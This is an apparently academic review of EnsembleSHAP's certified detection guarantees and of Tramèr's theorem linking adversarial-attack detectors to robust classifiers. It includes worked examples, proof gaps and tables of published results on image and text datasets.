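EnsembleSHAP reuses the 1,000 votes that the classifier has already collected, so it adds only 0.02 to 0.03 seconds of arithmetic. A general-purpose Shapley estimator would run the whole voting classifier on perhaps 1,000 masked inputs with 1,000 votes each, which is a million runs of the base classifier. With only 1,000 sampled subsets, some features appear in more subsets than others by chance, so the software divides each feature's winning votes by the number of sampled subsets that contain it.

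### The certified detection size

Suppose an attacker alters at most $T$ features of a clean input $x$ and changes the predicted label. EnsembleSHAP then lists the $e$ features with the highest scores for the new label. The certified detection size $D(x,T)$ is the largest $r$ such that the list must contain at least $r$ altered features, whatever the attack.

A case with one altered word shows why such a guarantee is possible. Suppose a classifier labels a 20-word review "positive" or "negative" by a vote over its four-word subsets, so each word is in 20% of the subsets. "Positive" gets 60% of the votes and "negative" gets 40%. For each word $i$, let $s_i$ be the share of "negative" votes among the subsets that contain it, which is $d$ times the word's importance for "negative". The lowest $s_i$ is 0.3 and the third-highest is 0.5. An attacker then replaces one word and makes "negative" win.

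1. "Negative" must have gained at least 10% of all votes, and only subsets with the replaced word can have changed. These make up 20% of all subsets, so at least half of them switched. The replaced word's share rises by at least 0.5, to 0.8 or more.
2. An unaltered word can gain only from subsets that it shares with the replaced word, which are 3/19 of the subsets it is in. Its share rises by at most 0.158.
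3. At most two words started above 0.5, so at most two unaltered words can end above 0.658. The replaced word is therefore in the top three.

With $e=3$, the certified detection size is 1.

For larger $T$, the theorem assumes that fewer than $r$ altered features are on the list and looks for a contradiction. At least $T-r+1$ altered features are then missing from it. The listed ones can account for only a limited part of the required gain, so the missing ones must share the rest, and the highest of them scores at least their average. If that is more than the lowest-ranked unaltered feature on the list can reach, the assumption is false. Multiplied by $d$, the condition is

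$$\frac{1}{T-r+1}\Bigl[\frac{d\,g}{2k}-(r-1)+\sum_{\text{lowest }T-r+1}s_i\Bigr]\;\ge\;s_{(e-r+1)}+1-\frac{\binom{d-1-T}{k-1}}{\binom{d-1}{k-1}}.$$

Here $g$ is the original label's lead over the new one, as a share of the votes, and $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest $s_i$ before the attack. A second condition adds up the gains of the unaltered features instead of bounding each separately. The certified size is the largest $r$ that satisfies either condition for every possible new label. Since the votes are a random sample, Wang and Jia replace each quantity with a cautious bound and report results at 99% confidence.

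Suppose the attacker replaces two words of a 20-word review that gets 75% "positive" votes, the two lowest $s_i$ are 0.2, and the third-highest is 0.35. For $r=1$ and $e=3$, the left side is $(1.25+0.4)/2=0.825$ and the right side is $0.35+0.298=0.648$, so the condition holds and the theorem guarantees that the top three words include at least one of the two replacements. For $r=2$, the left side falls to 0.45 and both conditions fail, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the top three include both.

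### Gaps in the proof

According to the proof, the new label must gain votes equal to at least half the original lead. This is true for two classes but not for more. Suppose the votes are 50 for "car", 40 for "truck" and 10 for "ship". If the attacker moves 11 votes from "car" to "ship", "truck" wins by 40 to 39 without gaining a vote. The altered features then need not become more important for "truck", so they need not appear on the list. In general, the new label must gain only $g-q_T$, which can be zero.

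The proof has a smaller gap when the attacker alters several features. Suppose an attack gains 12 votes from subsets with one altered feature and loses 4 from subsets with two. The new label gains 8 votes, but the altered features' combined credit rises only as much as it would from 4 votes, whereas the proof assumes at least 8. In the two-word example, only 3.2% of the subsets contain both replaced words. Allowing for them lowers the left side from 0.825 to about 0.75, so the guarantee still holds there.

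The published argument is therefore sound for two classes and one altered feature. A modest correction should extend it to several altered features, still with two classes. The results on data with more than two classes need a new calculation.

### Certified rates and tests on attacked text

The image results are among those affected. Wang and Jia treat 14-by-14-pixel patches as features, keep 5% of them in each subset and take 10,000 votes. The list contains the top 5% of patches. The certified detection rate is $D(x,T)/T$, averaged over the test images. ImageNette and ImageNet-100 are subsets of ImageNet.

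| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Rate, $T=1$ | Rate, $T=3$ | Rate, $T=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| ImageNette | 94% | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Even if a corrected proof gave the same rates, they would be less impressive than they look. One patch is in about 5% of the subsets, so altering it can't change the label if the winning label leads by more than 10 percentage points. A guarantee about "every successful attack with one patch" is true for such an image because no such attack exists. These images still count towards the average, and a large lead also makes the theorem's conditions easier to satisfy. An attack on five patches can succeed against a lead of up to about 46 points. An average over only the images whose label an attacker could change would be more useful.

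For text, Wang and Jia used BERT, a pretrained language model, as the base classifier and kept 20% of the words in each subset. The certified rate rose as the list got longer and fell as the attacker was allowed to alter more words. They also ran an actual attack, TextFooler, which replaces important words with synonyms until the label changes. They dropped its usual check that the meaning stays similar, which makes the attack stronger but less realistic. The last two columns cover the texts that the attack caused the model to misclassify, and show the average share of replaced words that appeared in the top ten.

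| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Words replaced, average | Found by EnsembleSHAP | Found by Shapley estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79% | 92% | 2.5 | 84% | 86% |
| IMDb | 86% | 56% | 14.3 | 29% | 24% |
| AG_News | 91% | 88% | 11.0 | 53% | 52% |

EnsembleSHAP finds replaced words about as well as ordinary Shapley estimates do, and somewhat better on IMDb. The Shapley estimates use the same number of runs as EnsembleSHAP but explain the base classifier rather than the vote. For a 250-word review, 1,000 runs cover only about four orderings of the words, which may explain why the Shapley estimates do worse on IMDb. SST-2 sentences have only about 21 words, so ten words chosen at random would already include nearly half of the replacements.

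EnsembleSHAP did better than the Shapley estimates in a test that deletes the highest-ranked words and checks whether the voting classifier's label changes. Without an attack, deleting the top 20% of words changed the label of 75% of IMDb reviews with EnsembleSHAP's rankings and 33% with the Shapley estimates.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Like TracLLM, EnsembleSHAP produces a list for every input, attacked or not, so it can locate altered features but cannot show whether an input has any. An operator could try to detect attacks with the deletion test by flagging every text whose label changes. On AG_News, deleting the top 10% of words changed the label of 90.5% of attacked texts but also of 17.5% of untouched ones. On IMDb, the figures were 98% and 60%.

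Computing the certificate also requires the clean input. A developer can compute it for a test set, but an operator who receives an altered text doesn't have the original votes and so can't determine the certified size. The proof assumes a fixed number of features, so it covers replaced words but not inserted ones.

It offers no protection against FGSM or PGD attacks that slightly change every pixel, because $T$ then equals $d$, every subset contains altered features and all the votes can change. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) does cover small changes to many pixels, by certifying each pixel's importance against perturbations with a limited $L_2$ size. This is useful to someone who relies on the attribution map, but a map that is guaranteed to stay the same can't help a detector reveal an attack.

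### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr's theorem covers small changes to every pixel and doesn't depend on how the detector works. Let $F$ be a classifier combined with a detector, so that it either returns a label or rejects the input. $F$ is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ for a clean input $x$ with true label $y$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either returns $y$ or rejects. From $F$, Tramèr builds a classifier $G$ that never rejects:

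1. Run $F$ on the received input $\hat x$. If $F$ returns a label, return the same label.
2. Otherwise, search all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that $F$ accepts, and return its label.
3. If there is none, return a random label.

$G$ is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ wherever $F$ is robust at $\varepsilon$. To prove this, take any $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$. If $F$ accepts $\hat x$, its label is $y$, because $\hat x$ is also within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If $F$ rejects $\hat x$, the search must find something, because $x$ itself is within reach and $F$ accepts it. Any accepted input $x'$ that the search finds satisfies

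$$\|x-x'\|\le\|x-\hat x\|+\|\hat x-x'\|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon,$$

so $F$ must label it $y$. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors in a triple but correct only one.

The search makes $G$ impractical. Trying just three values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would require checking about $10^{1466}$ images. Gradient methods might find an accepted image sooner, but they are not guaranteed to do so with a neural network.

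Tramèr also proves a converse. A defender can turn a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector robust at $\varepsilon$ by rejecting any input within $\varepsilon/2$ of another that the classifier labels differently. This requires a similar search, and the detector may reject clean inputs near a class boundary.

The theorem doesn't rule out robust detectors. But $G$ needs no training data beyond what $F$ used, and Tramèr cites evidence that a lack of data, rather than of computing power, limits today's robust classifiers. If a detector's results imply a far better classifier than any known one, the detector could therefore be a breakthrough, but the test was probably too weak. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) uses ideas from cryptography to study how detecting attacks relates to mitigating them.

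### Checking published detection rates

To compare a detector with robust classifiers, Tramèr adds the detector's false-positive rate, the share of attacks it misses and the classifier's ordinary error rate. One minus this sum is a lower bound on the robust accuracy implied by the published results. For 12 of the 14 detectors he examined, the bound exceeded the accuracy of the best known classifier at half the distance. His table includes the three detectors that Yang and colleagues compared with ML-LOO, and the one by Jha and colleagues that masks the pixels with the highest integrated gradients.

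| Detector and dataset | Distance and budget $\varepsilon$ | Implied robust accuracy, at least | Best classifier at $\varepsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID, MNIST | $L_2$, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| KD+BU, CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Jha and colleagues, ImageNet | $L_\infty$, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, but Tramèr treats their results as if they covered every attack within the budget. The attribution detector passes this check only because its results are modest.

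Saito and Wang's detector does much worse. Its accuracy of 99.87% on equal numbers of clean and attacked images means that its false-positive rate and the share of attacks it misses add up to 0.26%. If the classifier labels 74% of clean images correctly, as Ghorbani and Zou's Inception-v3 did, and an attack may change each pixel by a tenth of its range (about 26/255), these results would imply a robust accuracy of about 74% at 13/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reaches 5%.

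Fidel and colleagues report an AUC of 0.966, which isn't enough for such a check because it doesn't give a pair of error rates. Under the bell-curve assumption, their CIFAR-10 detector would miss 17% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. Subtracting both rates and the classifier's 6.6% error from 100% leaves an implied robust accuracy of 71%. This would be unremarkable for a budget of 8/255, since the best classifier in the comparison reaches 79% at 4/255, but a breakthrough for 20/255, since the best result at 10/255 is 59%. Fidel and colleagues mixed many attacks and budgets, so their overall AUC doesn't support either conclusion.

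To be robust at a given attack budget, a detector must also catch attacks that use less of it. The version of Yang and colleagues' ML-LOO detector trained on mixed budgets caught 89% of PGD examples at $\varepsilon=0.03$, with 1% false positives, but only 9% at 0.005. If the 89% held for every attack within the 0.03 budget, and the classifier is about 92% accurate, this would imply a robust accuracy of about 80% at 0.015, close to the best known. The result at 0.005 rules this out for any large set of images on which the smaller attack works.

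Certified defences can be compared more reliably, because their robust accuracy is proved rather than estimated from attacks. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector reached 37% at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. A certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. These results would be expected if the option to reject an input roughly doubles the perturbation size a defence can handle but does little else.

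The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as the $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances and the number of replaced words all do. The size of a sticker or patch does not obey it, because a single patch that covers two small patches in opposite corners of an image must cover almost the whole image. The theorem therefore does not settle whether detecting patches is much easier than classifying patched images correctly.
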